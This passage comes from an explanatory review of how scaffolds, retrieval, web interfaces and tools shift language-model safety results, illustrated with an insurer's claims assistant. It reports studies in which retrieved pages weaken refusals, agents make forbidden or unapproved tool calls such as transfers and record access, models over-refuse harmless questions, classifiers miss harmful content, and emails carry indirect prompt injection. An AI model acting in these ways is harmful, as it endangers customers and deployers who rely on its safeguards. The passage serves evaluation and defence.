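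None of these scaffolds had live tools such as web access, a document store, a mailbox or a payment system. ReAct had a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search limited to the prompt, and the model called one of them in about a quarter of the runs. The small ReAct effect is decent evidence that a reasoning loop barely changes these scores, but it provides no evidence about an assistant that reads strangers' emails and moves money.

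The averages also conceal large differences between models. The table gives each model's direct score and the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
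| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Among the five models with complete data, Opus came first in all four configurations, so a buyer who chose by direct score would have picked the top-scoring model for each. But its lead over the runner-up was about 12 points in direct use and about 2 under map-reduce, so a buyer using map-reduce might have paid for an advantage that mostly disappeared.

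The sharpest contrast was in sycophancy. When tested directly, Opus resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of answers and Llama 4 in 11.0%. Under the map-reduce scaffold, Opus fell to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose to 29.8% on the same questions, which cut the gap between them from 38 points to 2.4. The average across all five models changed by only 0.4 points.

In an exploratory analysis, Gringras examined the sub-questions that the models wrote for their workers. When these mentioned the user's political leaning, values or stated opinions, 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus included such details in its sub-questions about twice as often as Llama did. This may explain part of the split, but he didn't vary the details experimentally, so the evidence is only correlational.

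Even the multi-agent scaffold, which did little harm on average, had sizeable effects that partly cancelled out. It raised truthfulness by 4.1 points but cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on the BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer. A plausible reason is that a critic looking for bias pushes the model towards saying the answer can't be determined.

A follow-up experiment supports that reading. Gringras kept the number of model calls at four and changed only the instructions for the review steps. Stern instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Stern instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six. Mild instructions changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points in every model. The wording evidently mattered more than the number of calls. An insurer that adds a reviewing model and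 tells it to be alert to fraud might similarly start delaying honest claims.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and this mattered a great deal under map-reduce. The step that splits up the question receives the full question, including the options, but usually leaves the options out of the sub-questions it writes, such as "analyse the context for relevant information". Each worker receives only its own sub-question, so it usually gives a free-form answer without knowing the options. The reducer receives the original question with the options and has to convert the workers' answers into a choice of A, B or C.

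Gringras traced this by recording what the model received at each step. Signs of answer options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step (some questions had no options). They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

He then put the options back. He gave them to every worker, with a note to consider them, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ.

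| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Restoring the missing options, an oversight that an engineer could fix in one line, recovered nearly all of the loss for Opus and less than half for GPT-5.2, but didn't improve Llama's results. The fix also changes the workers' prompts in other ways, so the recovered share may not be due only to the options.

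A small pilot suggests that the fault lies more in one implementation than in map-reduce itself. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's version scored 28 points below direct prompting. A map-reduce chain from LangChain, a popular library for building applications, scored only 4 points below it, and the workers in that chain also see the original question. A deployer's own scaffold could resemble either. If the insurer splits a long claim file among several workers, the instruction to pay nothing without an adjuster's approval might reach only one of them.

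### Multiple choice or free text

The missing options led Gringras to ask how much a safety score depends on the question format. He gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, for a total of 4,400 answers.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
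| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Format thus changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, at least as much as most of the scaffold effects. Some of this difference may come from the scoring. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open-ended ones, and a lenient judge would inflate the open-ended scores. Gringras found no sign of leniency in an audit of 30 BBQ answers, but a language model did that audit too.

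Format also changed which model did best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus), while Opus did best in open-ended answers (75.0%, against 60.0%). The claims assistant writes emails rather than answering multiple-choice questions, so an insurer should probably give more weight to the open-ended ranking.

Gringras reports that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. Scaffolds can still matter for a particular model and task, because the 0.5% counts only the scaffold's average effect across all models and benchmarks. Opus's loss and Llama's gain on sycophancy, for example, largely offset each other in that average. The 15.1% mostly reflects differences in difficulty among four unrelated benchmarks. Neither percentage is useful to someone who has already chosen a model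 and a task.

The study has other limits. Its benchmarks stand in for everyday safety properties, and Gringras did not test deception, cyberattacks or help with weapons. He built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which could have favoured Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points and remains highly significant. The results also depended heavily on the scoring method. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching for keywords. Gringras compared this method with a language-model judge and found that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Deployers who use simple scoring methods in their own tests could make similar errors.

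### The same scaffold on different models

If a scaffold's effect depends on the model, a fix that worked with one model may fail with its replacement. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested for this dependence in verification support, which means helping the user check an answer, for instance by stating assumptions and uncertainties. They combined three frontier models with four scaffolds, from a plain chatbot to a prompt that explicitly asked for verification support, and collected 180 transcripts. Trained coders rated the transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced them. The explicit prompt raised one model's ratings to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's.

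If the transcripts were evenly spread, each pairing of model and scaffold had only 15, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The contrast between a perfect score and no change is harder to attribute to chance. That contrast is unexpected in a paper that warns against relying on model-level tests, because the scaffold was constant and the model made the difference. If an insurer's adjusters rely on the assistant to flag uncertainty, the insurer would need to test that behavior again whenever it changes models.

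Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 published alignment benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user verify it.

### Website, API and search

A deployer's product can differ from what the developer tested even without an elaborate scaffold. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant the same 401 questions through the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's API. The website is an application with OpenAI's own instructions and moderation. Through each route, they asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, collecting 4,812 responses in total. The questions came from BBQ and from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with seven categories of safety question.

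| Benchmark | Web search | API accuracy | Website accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

With search off, the website was 2 to 3 points less accurate than the API, and the difference was statistically clear only on SafetyBench. Turning search on lowered accuracy in every case. On SafetyBench, it lowered the API's accuracy by nearly 8 points, making the API less accurate than the website. The models could answer most of these questions without looking anything up, so the result doesn't imply that search would hurt an assistant that needs to find a customer's policy.

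Much of the disagreement between the website and the API was randomness. On BBQ without search, a website answer and an API answer to the same question differed 13% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two API answers and 10% for two website answers. Up to 21% of questions got inconsistent answers across three identical runs. If a deployer runs each test question only once, a change of a few points after an update may be noise.

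The model's sources differed between the two interfaces far more than its answers did, with only 4% of the web addresses it cited appearing in both. If the insurer needs its assistant to justify decisions with particular documents, an accuracy score from another interface is little help, even if the accuracy carries over.

Encarnación and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about refusals, arguing that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. The model refused six times across four questions, and it refused three of those questions in only one of three runs. Their argument holds for a guardrail against dangerous requests, but these were bias questions that mentioned age, religion or race, and six refusals are too few to show how such a guardrail would behave.

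### When each part works and the whole fails

All of these studies vary one or two parts of an application. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that evaluators should also study cascades, in which one component changes what the next one receives. The effects can grow, shrink or cancel out by the time a response reaches the user.

The paper's example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed, and a database adds his recent messages about deadlines and working late. An outside service reads the combined text and classifies it as a mental-health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan. A language model then writes a reply suited to someone in crisis, and the system files a formal report. The employee was only having a bad afternoon. Yet the database found relevant messages, the outside service's classification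 was defensible given the text it received, and the model followed the plan.

Neumann and Singh describe the concept of a cascade and illustrate it with an invented case, but they don't measure how often cascades occur. Gringras measured one in a map-reduce scaffold, using benchmark questions. The splitting step produced sensible sub-questions, the workers received no indication that answer options existed, and the reducer combined their outputs. Of the resulting errors, 91.9% were confident wrong answers, with nothing in the output to warn a user.

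Multiplying the reliability of each step in a chain gives a first estimate of the chain's reliability. If five steps each work 98% of the time, independently, all five work in about 90% of runs. In practice the steps are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. A later step may catch an earlier mistake, as when an adjuster rejects a payment, or make it more credible, as when the model quotes an outdated policy accurately and in full.

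Neumann and Singh also describe a stakeholder cascade, in which different organisations influence different parts of a system's behaviour. Usually none of them sees the whole system, which makes it harder to work out what went wrong and who should fix it. If the claims assistant retrieves the 2023 policy wording, applies it correctly and pays £640 that the 2025 wording excludes, the model developer can show that the model read the clause properly. The payment vendor can show that the transfer matched the request, and the insurer's IT department can show that the amount was under the limit.

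## What does adding retrieval change?

The claims assistant's outdated policy wording came from its retrieval step. Deployers add retrieval to make answers more accurate and up to date, and it usually does if the search works. It can at the same time make the model more willing to help with a harmful request, even if nobody has planted a misleading document.

### Harmful questions with Wikipedia attached

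*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether models are safer when they are told to base their answers on a clean document store. Eleven models answered 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the paragraphs gave nearly the same results as restricting them to the paragraphs.

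Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with the documents. The table shows six of the eleven.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
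| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Of the sets of five paragraphs, 94.7% contained no harmful answer and 5.3% contained at least one, so for Llama-3-8B:

$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 7.5\% + 1.7\% = 9.2\%$$

Safe documents therefore accounted for about four fifths of Llama's unsafe answers. Questions with safe documents make up nearly the whole set, so Llama's unsafe-answer rate on them without documents must also have been about 0.3%, and the mix of questions can't explain this result. The gap between safe and unsafe documents is harder to interpret. Most of the unsafe sets concerned malware, so those questions may differ from the rest in other ways. An and colleagues also counted a document as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, which probably left some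 harmful text in the "safe" group.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents. Sometimes the model repurposed information from the document, such as using a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from its own training. An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly covers questions asked without documents, and that a request to summarise sources differs enough to get past it. They didn't test this explanation directly, but they found that a single document could change a model's behaviour and that more documents tended to make it worse.

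Gemma seems to be an exception, but mainly because it was bad at the task. A model that can't find the answer in a document will look safe on this kind of test. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, Gemma refused 22.2% of the time and got only 42.5% right.

Adding documents left the ranking of models from safest to least safe mostly the same, apart from Gemma, so a deployer choosing by the no-document score would usually have chosen well. Jailbreak results carried over much less. An and colleagues optimised prompts to break Llama-3-8B's refusals when it had no documents, and most of those prompts stopped working once documents were added.

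The study's definition of "unsafe" wouldn't suit every deployer. Its 16 categories include tailored financial advice and unauthorised practice of law, but a legal publisher whose assistant searches statutes presumably wants it to answer legal questions, as An and colleagues acknowledge. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of the categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it.

### Agents that run their own searches

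*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that write their own queries and decide when to search. The agents used GPT-4o-mini or one of four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and could search Wikipedia or the open web. On one of the two harm benchmarks, adding Wikipedia search lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 96% to 85% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 96% to 68%. With web search, Qwen2.5-3B refused 55% of requests in one agent framework and 82% in another, so refusal rates also depended on the software around the search.

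Instructions to consider safety before searching and to check the answer afterwards usually recovered part of the loss, but not always. GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia refused fewer requests with the instructions (76%) than without them (85%).

Yu and colleagues claim that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, whose refusal behaviour has been deliberately removed. On the bias benchmarks, several agents did refuse less often than the uncensored versions. On both harm benchmarks, the uncensored version refused least for all four open models, but retrieval weakened refusals about as much as uncensoring did for some models and far less for others. On one of these benchmarks, Mistral refused 47% of requests with web search in one framework and 46% when uncensored, while Qwen refused at least 62% with search and 10% when uncensored.

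They also conclude that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the agent retrieves. In agents built on Llama 3.2, going from one document to repeated searches with ten documents each made little further difference, and neither did improving the search so that it found 49.7% of the relevant documents rather than 16.8%. These results support the narrower conclusion that the loss depends little on how much the agent retrieves or how well it searches. Every agent was looking for material related to the request, so the experiment can't show what happens when the documents are about something else.

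### Does it matter what the documents contain?

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, did vary the topic. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and rated each page from 1 (opposes the harmful behaviour) to 5 (enables it). They tested eight open models in four conditions. A language model scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

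| Condition | What the model receives | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| Inline | The page's text and the request in one prompt | 2.47 |
| Agent | A request to fetch the page and use it for the harmful task | 2.66 |
| DEFER | A harmless request to fetch the page, then the harmful request in the next turn | 2.44 |

Most of the increase came from having the text in the prompt. The tool call added a bit more, and DEFER removed that extra increase by separating the fetch from the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues attribute the difference to a "commitment bias", meaning that a model that has already fetched a page for a harmful purpose is less likely to refuse afterwards. Adding a harmless turn before the usual fetch-and-answer request gave only about 35% of DEFER's benefit, so the timing of the fetch seems to matter.

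Even pages that argue against the harmful behaviour raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, which Nawal and colleagues call the "Safe Source Paradox". In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after it received a fire warden's page about evacuation. The harmful details in such answers were often absent from the page, so the model must have supplied them. When the researchers masked the page's topic words, the model went back to refusing. Pages on unrelated topics gave an average score of 1.72, slightly below the control.

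A claims assistant could have the same problem. If a customer asks how to make a slow leak look like a burst pipe, the search will probably return the policy's clauses on gradual damage and fraud, which discourage the plan but are on the same topic.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested the effect of a document's topic separately from the effect of its containing the answer. They wrote harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer and put 346 of them to five open models. Each model saw the questions with no documents, with documents that included the answer ("oracle"), with related documents that did not include it ("on-topic"), and with random harmless documents. The table gives the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

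| Model | No documents | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Automated judges also rated how harmful the answers were. The harm rates were lower than the accuracy figures, but the oracle documents again produced the most harm in every model. With on-topic documents, the harm rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about the same as with no documents or lower, Phi's was slightly higher, and Qwen's was clearly higher.

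The models behaved most safely when given random documents, which is evidence against the idea that any long context weakens refusals. But this safety is unreliable, because the models often declined on the grounds that the documents (about gardening, say) didn't contain the answer, not that the request was dangerous. The same model might well comply once the search improves.

### Why the studies disagree

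Nawal and colleagues found that related pages make models less safe on average, even when the pages oppose the request. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found no consistent effect from related documents that do not contain the answer. The choice of models explains much of the difference. Four of the eight models Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Opposing pages raised the harm scores of those four by about 0.70 points on average, compared with 0.20 for the other four.

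Both studies tested three of the same models, and their results for these models largely agree. Related documents made Qwen2.5-7B considerably worse in both studies. Gemma-3-12B got no worse in either, and Llama-3.1-8B changed little. The Llama result is less certain because 47% of its agent runs in the first study ended with a tool call and no answer. A deployer that knows which model it uses can learn more from that model's results than from either study's average.

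The kind of question probably matters too. RSB's questions are about particular facts, so without the passage that contains the answer, a model lacks much of what it needs. An and colleagues included requests to write harmful content, such as a misleading speech denying climate change. A model can write that from almost any article about climate change, including one on how to counter climate denial. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests of this kind, which may be why on-topic documents did less damage in their tests.

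Retrieval can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports tests in which Llama-3-8B received harmless questions along with documents that contained harmful text. Its refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful documents, and placing one between two harmless documents doubled the refusal rate. An and colleagues found that the same model answered more harmful questions when given documents. An insurer's assistant could make both errors, helping a dishonest claimant and refusing an honest one whose claim involves arson.

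### When the model decides whether to search

Most of these tests supply the documents automatically or tell the model to fetch them. An agent can also decline to search, which doesn't guarantee a safe answer. In a follow-up study, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a harmful request with a web address and counted harm with and without a tool call:

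$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no call})$$

Mistral-7B called the tool for 7.8% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls led to a harmful answer. It also gave harmful answers from memory to another 59.5% of requests, which brings the total to about 67%. A test that counted harm only after a tool call would miss the answers from memory and give a total of 7.8%. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool for 70.3% of requests and gave harmful answers after 60.1% of those calls, or 42.2% of all requests. It gave no harmful answers without a call.

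The models also wrote a refusal alongside about a third of the tool calls they made for harmful requests. This may not matter much when the tool only reads web pages, but some tools do more than that, and an evaluator who reads only the final text would miss the call either way.

Filters offer limited help. In their earlier study, Nawal and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to screen the pages, and it flagged only 39.4% of those that directly enabled the harmful behaviour. Given the request and the page together, it caught 86.1% of harmful pairs and raised no false alarms on 488 harmless ones. The detection rate fell to 35.0% when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages, so the filter was evidently reacting mostly to the request. Screening the answers afterwards caught many harmful ones, but 21–25% of its alarms or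 checks on acceptable material were errors, which is a high rate for a busy service.

At that false-positive rate, an insurer would block more than one acceptable reply in five.

### How far this applies to current models

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, and none of the retrieval studies above tested a frontier model released in 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

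The closed models that researchers tested were usually more robust. When An and colleagues added Wikipedia, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate barely changed, but GPT-4o's more than tripled. Nawal and colleagues found that opposing pages raised harm scores in all six closed models they tried, but by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. The increases were larger for DeepSeek-V3 (0.22), Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.39) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.61). Newer models may well have improved further, but results vary too much between models for a deployer to assume so.

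Newer models have shown encouraging results on a related task. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screens, and pairs each harmful task with a matching harmless one. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 took the harmful action in 0.0% of runs and completed 78.4% of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs at low effort and 0.2% at high effort. But at high effort it also failed to finish 94.7% of the harmful tasks and 74.7% of the harmless ones, so part of its apparent safety, as with Gemma, came from failing to complete tasks.

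Automated judges add more uncertainty. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three judges and found only moderate to substantial agreement between them. On questions about fraud and scams, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of answers and WildGuard 16.2%, while ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%. An insurer that used only ShieldGemma to check for answers that help with fraud would find almost none. The overall trends across conditions were similar with all three judges, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

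### Are the answers more accurate?

In Yu and colleagues' tests, the agents that refused less often also answered ordinary questions better. Retrieval from Wikipedia raised Llama 3.2's average quality score from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5.

The gain depends heavily on what the search returns. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also gave their five models 1,000 harmless questions. Without documents, the models answered 4–10% correctly. With documents that contained the answer, they got 82–92% right, but when the researchers mixed in distracting passages and limited the useful text, accuracy fell to 20–33%. Testing the models alone would have understated their accuracy with a good search and would not have shown how much a poor search lowers it.

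Law has some of the longest-running evidence. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which public chatbots answered questions about US federal court cases, with hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Stanford researchers later tested commercial research tools that retrieve legal sources before answering. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that the tools from Lexis and Westlaw gave incorrect information 17–34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Retrieval reduced errors, but lawyers still needed to check the answers. Both the models and the products have since changed, so these figures are out of date. Error rates also depend heavily on the questions asked, as GPT-4's rates of 58% and 43% show.

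### One model, two search methods

A more recent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), shows how much the search itself contributes. It combined four models with two retrievers. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5 ranks them by similarity of meaning. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French about a national civil code. The table shows the share of answers with at least one claim the evidence did not support.

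| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

Switching the retriever from BM25 to E5 nearly doubled GPT-5's error rate on the GDPR and more than doubled it on the civil code, while GPT-4 improved. On both bodies of law, GPT-5 was the better choice with BM25 but the worse one with E5. A factuality score for each model alone can't show this reversal, because it gives the same ranking whichever retriever the deployer picks.

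Answer length also matters because each additional claim is another chance for error. GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per GDPR answer, and only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. This is close to the 24% expected if errors were independent, calculated as $1-(1-0.015)^{18}$. A developer could fairly describe this system as 98.5% accurate even though customers would find an unsupported claim in about one answer out of five.

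An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. For some systems, the stricter rate is higher than the broader one (16.6% against 8.3% for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code). That is impossible if both rates are calculated from the same set of claims, so the stricter figures are hard to interpret.

Questions written from the point of view of legal experts also generally led to fewer hallucinations than questions written from the point of view of civil officers or ordinary citizens. In a separate set of 142 questions that experts wrote by hand, those with a false premise were particularly difficult. Most insurance customers are not experts, and some will ask questions with a false premise, such as when they will be paid for something their policy does not cover.

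### A real source can still be the wrong one

Retrieval makes invented sources less likely, but a real source may still not support the answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date and procedural situation. An accurate quotation from an outdated policy would fail that test.

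Similar sourcing problems have appeared in AI assistants' answers about the news. In a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. A test that only checked the answers' facts against a reference would have missed many of the sourcing problems.

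Sometimes the model doesn't use the documents at all. An and colleagues gave models random paragraphs, told them to answer only from those, and asked questions whose answers weren't in them. A model that followed the instruction should have scored close to zero. Llama-3-8B scored 0.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9%, but Phi-3-Medium scored 28.8%, which means it was answering from memory. Those answers would count as correct on a general-knowledge test, but in the claims assistant, answering from memory could produce a plausible account of what household policies usually cover when the customer had asked about her own.

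## What risks come with tools and outside content?

Most of the harm a chatbot can do depends on a person acting on its text, whereas a scaffold carries out a model's tool calls directly. If the claims assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers flooding, an adjuster can still correct the answer before the insurer pays, but if it sends £640 to the wrong account, the money may be gone before anyone reads the trace. Safety tests have mostly checked whether models refuse harmful requests in conversation, so a deployer that adds tools needs to know whether the model will also refuse to carry out harmful requests with them.

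### Refusing in chat and refusing with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching harmful requests with and without tools. The requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law, and the tools included ones for starting a wire transfer, fetching a patient's record and changing a student's grade. A program marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it left out a required approval or sent data to an unapproved outside recipient. The researchers counted how often each model, when it had tools, made an unsafe call on requests it had refused in chat.

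| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call on those requests, all instructions | Neutral instructions | Safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Nobody was attacking the models in these runs, although a quarter of the requests, both in chat and with tools, included a role-play or a justification. When the researchers added jailbreak-style pressure in separate runs, Qwen's rate rose from 52% to 66%, but Llama's stayed at 23% and Gemma's fell slightly, so such pressure can't be the main explanation for the gap.

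Part of the gap may come from wording, because the requests in the tool runs named specific tools and the chat requests did not. Command R's low rate is less reassuring because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. False alarms explain little, since the program flagged only 1.4–3.4% of runs with harmless requests.

Comparisons like this can also overstate how often a model refuses in chat. A chatbot that replies "I can't transfer money" may simply have no tool for doing so. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful or not allowed.

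Gupta and colleagues also measured the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. Earlier research had linked refusals in chat to a single direction in these activations. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the signal to its chat level reversed between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call. The weaker signal therefore explains part of the gap. Strengthening it isn't a practical fix, though, because raising it enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also stopped harmless tool use or degraded the output.

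Larger commercial models have a similar problem, although the evidence for them mostly involves jailbreaks. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models tools that could reach sensitive data and used jailbreaks in five of every seven scenarios. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other five models. Claude called no tools in 74% of runs, which accounts for most of its lead. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

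Instructions mattered a great deal here too. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with neutral instructions, 73% with a paragraph about checking authorisation, and 16% with a paragraph that encouraged tool use. An insurer's instruction to "always look up the claim before answering" resembles the paragraph that encouraged tool use, though the insurer may not think of it as a safety setting.

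Sometimes the models refused in their final reply after making a forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made such a call in 211 of the 266 runs that ended in a refusal (79%). The figure for Claude was 7%. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last reply, so some of these models may have read the records and then declined to pass them on, which is better than disclosing them. With a payment tool, a refusal after the call would come too late. The researchers also tried blocking forbidden calls in software. The models attempted them about as often as before, but leaked less personal data in their replies.

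Older models also refused less often as agents than in chat. *AgentHarm* (2024) reports that, under the same jailbreak template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% of tasks in chat and 29.5% as an agent. For GPT-4o, the rates were 31.8% and 9.1%.

### How text in an email becomes a command

In these tests, the person giving the instructions wanted something harmful. With indirect prompt injection, the user may be entirely honest, and the attacker is someone who can get text in front of the model. *AutoPI* (2026) describes the model's input as

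$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$$

where $s$ is the deployer's instructions, $u$ is the user's message and $d$ is data such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool results. The attacker writes part of $d$, and the attack works if the model treats that part as an instruction and violates the intent of $s$ or $u$.

The three parts are separate in the notation, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. A scaffold can put markers around the data and include an instruction not to obey anything between them. This makes attacks harder, but the markers and the instruction are also text that the model has to interpret.

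Prompt injection resembles an older database weakness called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. According to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have such a remedy, because language models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions. On this view, defenders can make attacks less likely or less damaging, but can't rule them out.

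The claims assistant has a further difficulty because a customer's email is both $u$ and $d$. The assistant should act on her request for an update on her own claim, but not on a request for someone else's file. A rule to ignore every instruction in an email would prevent it from acting on legitimate requests.

### How testers measure injection

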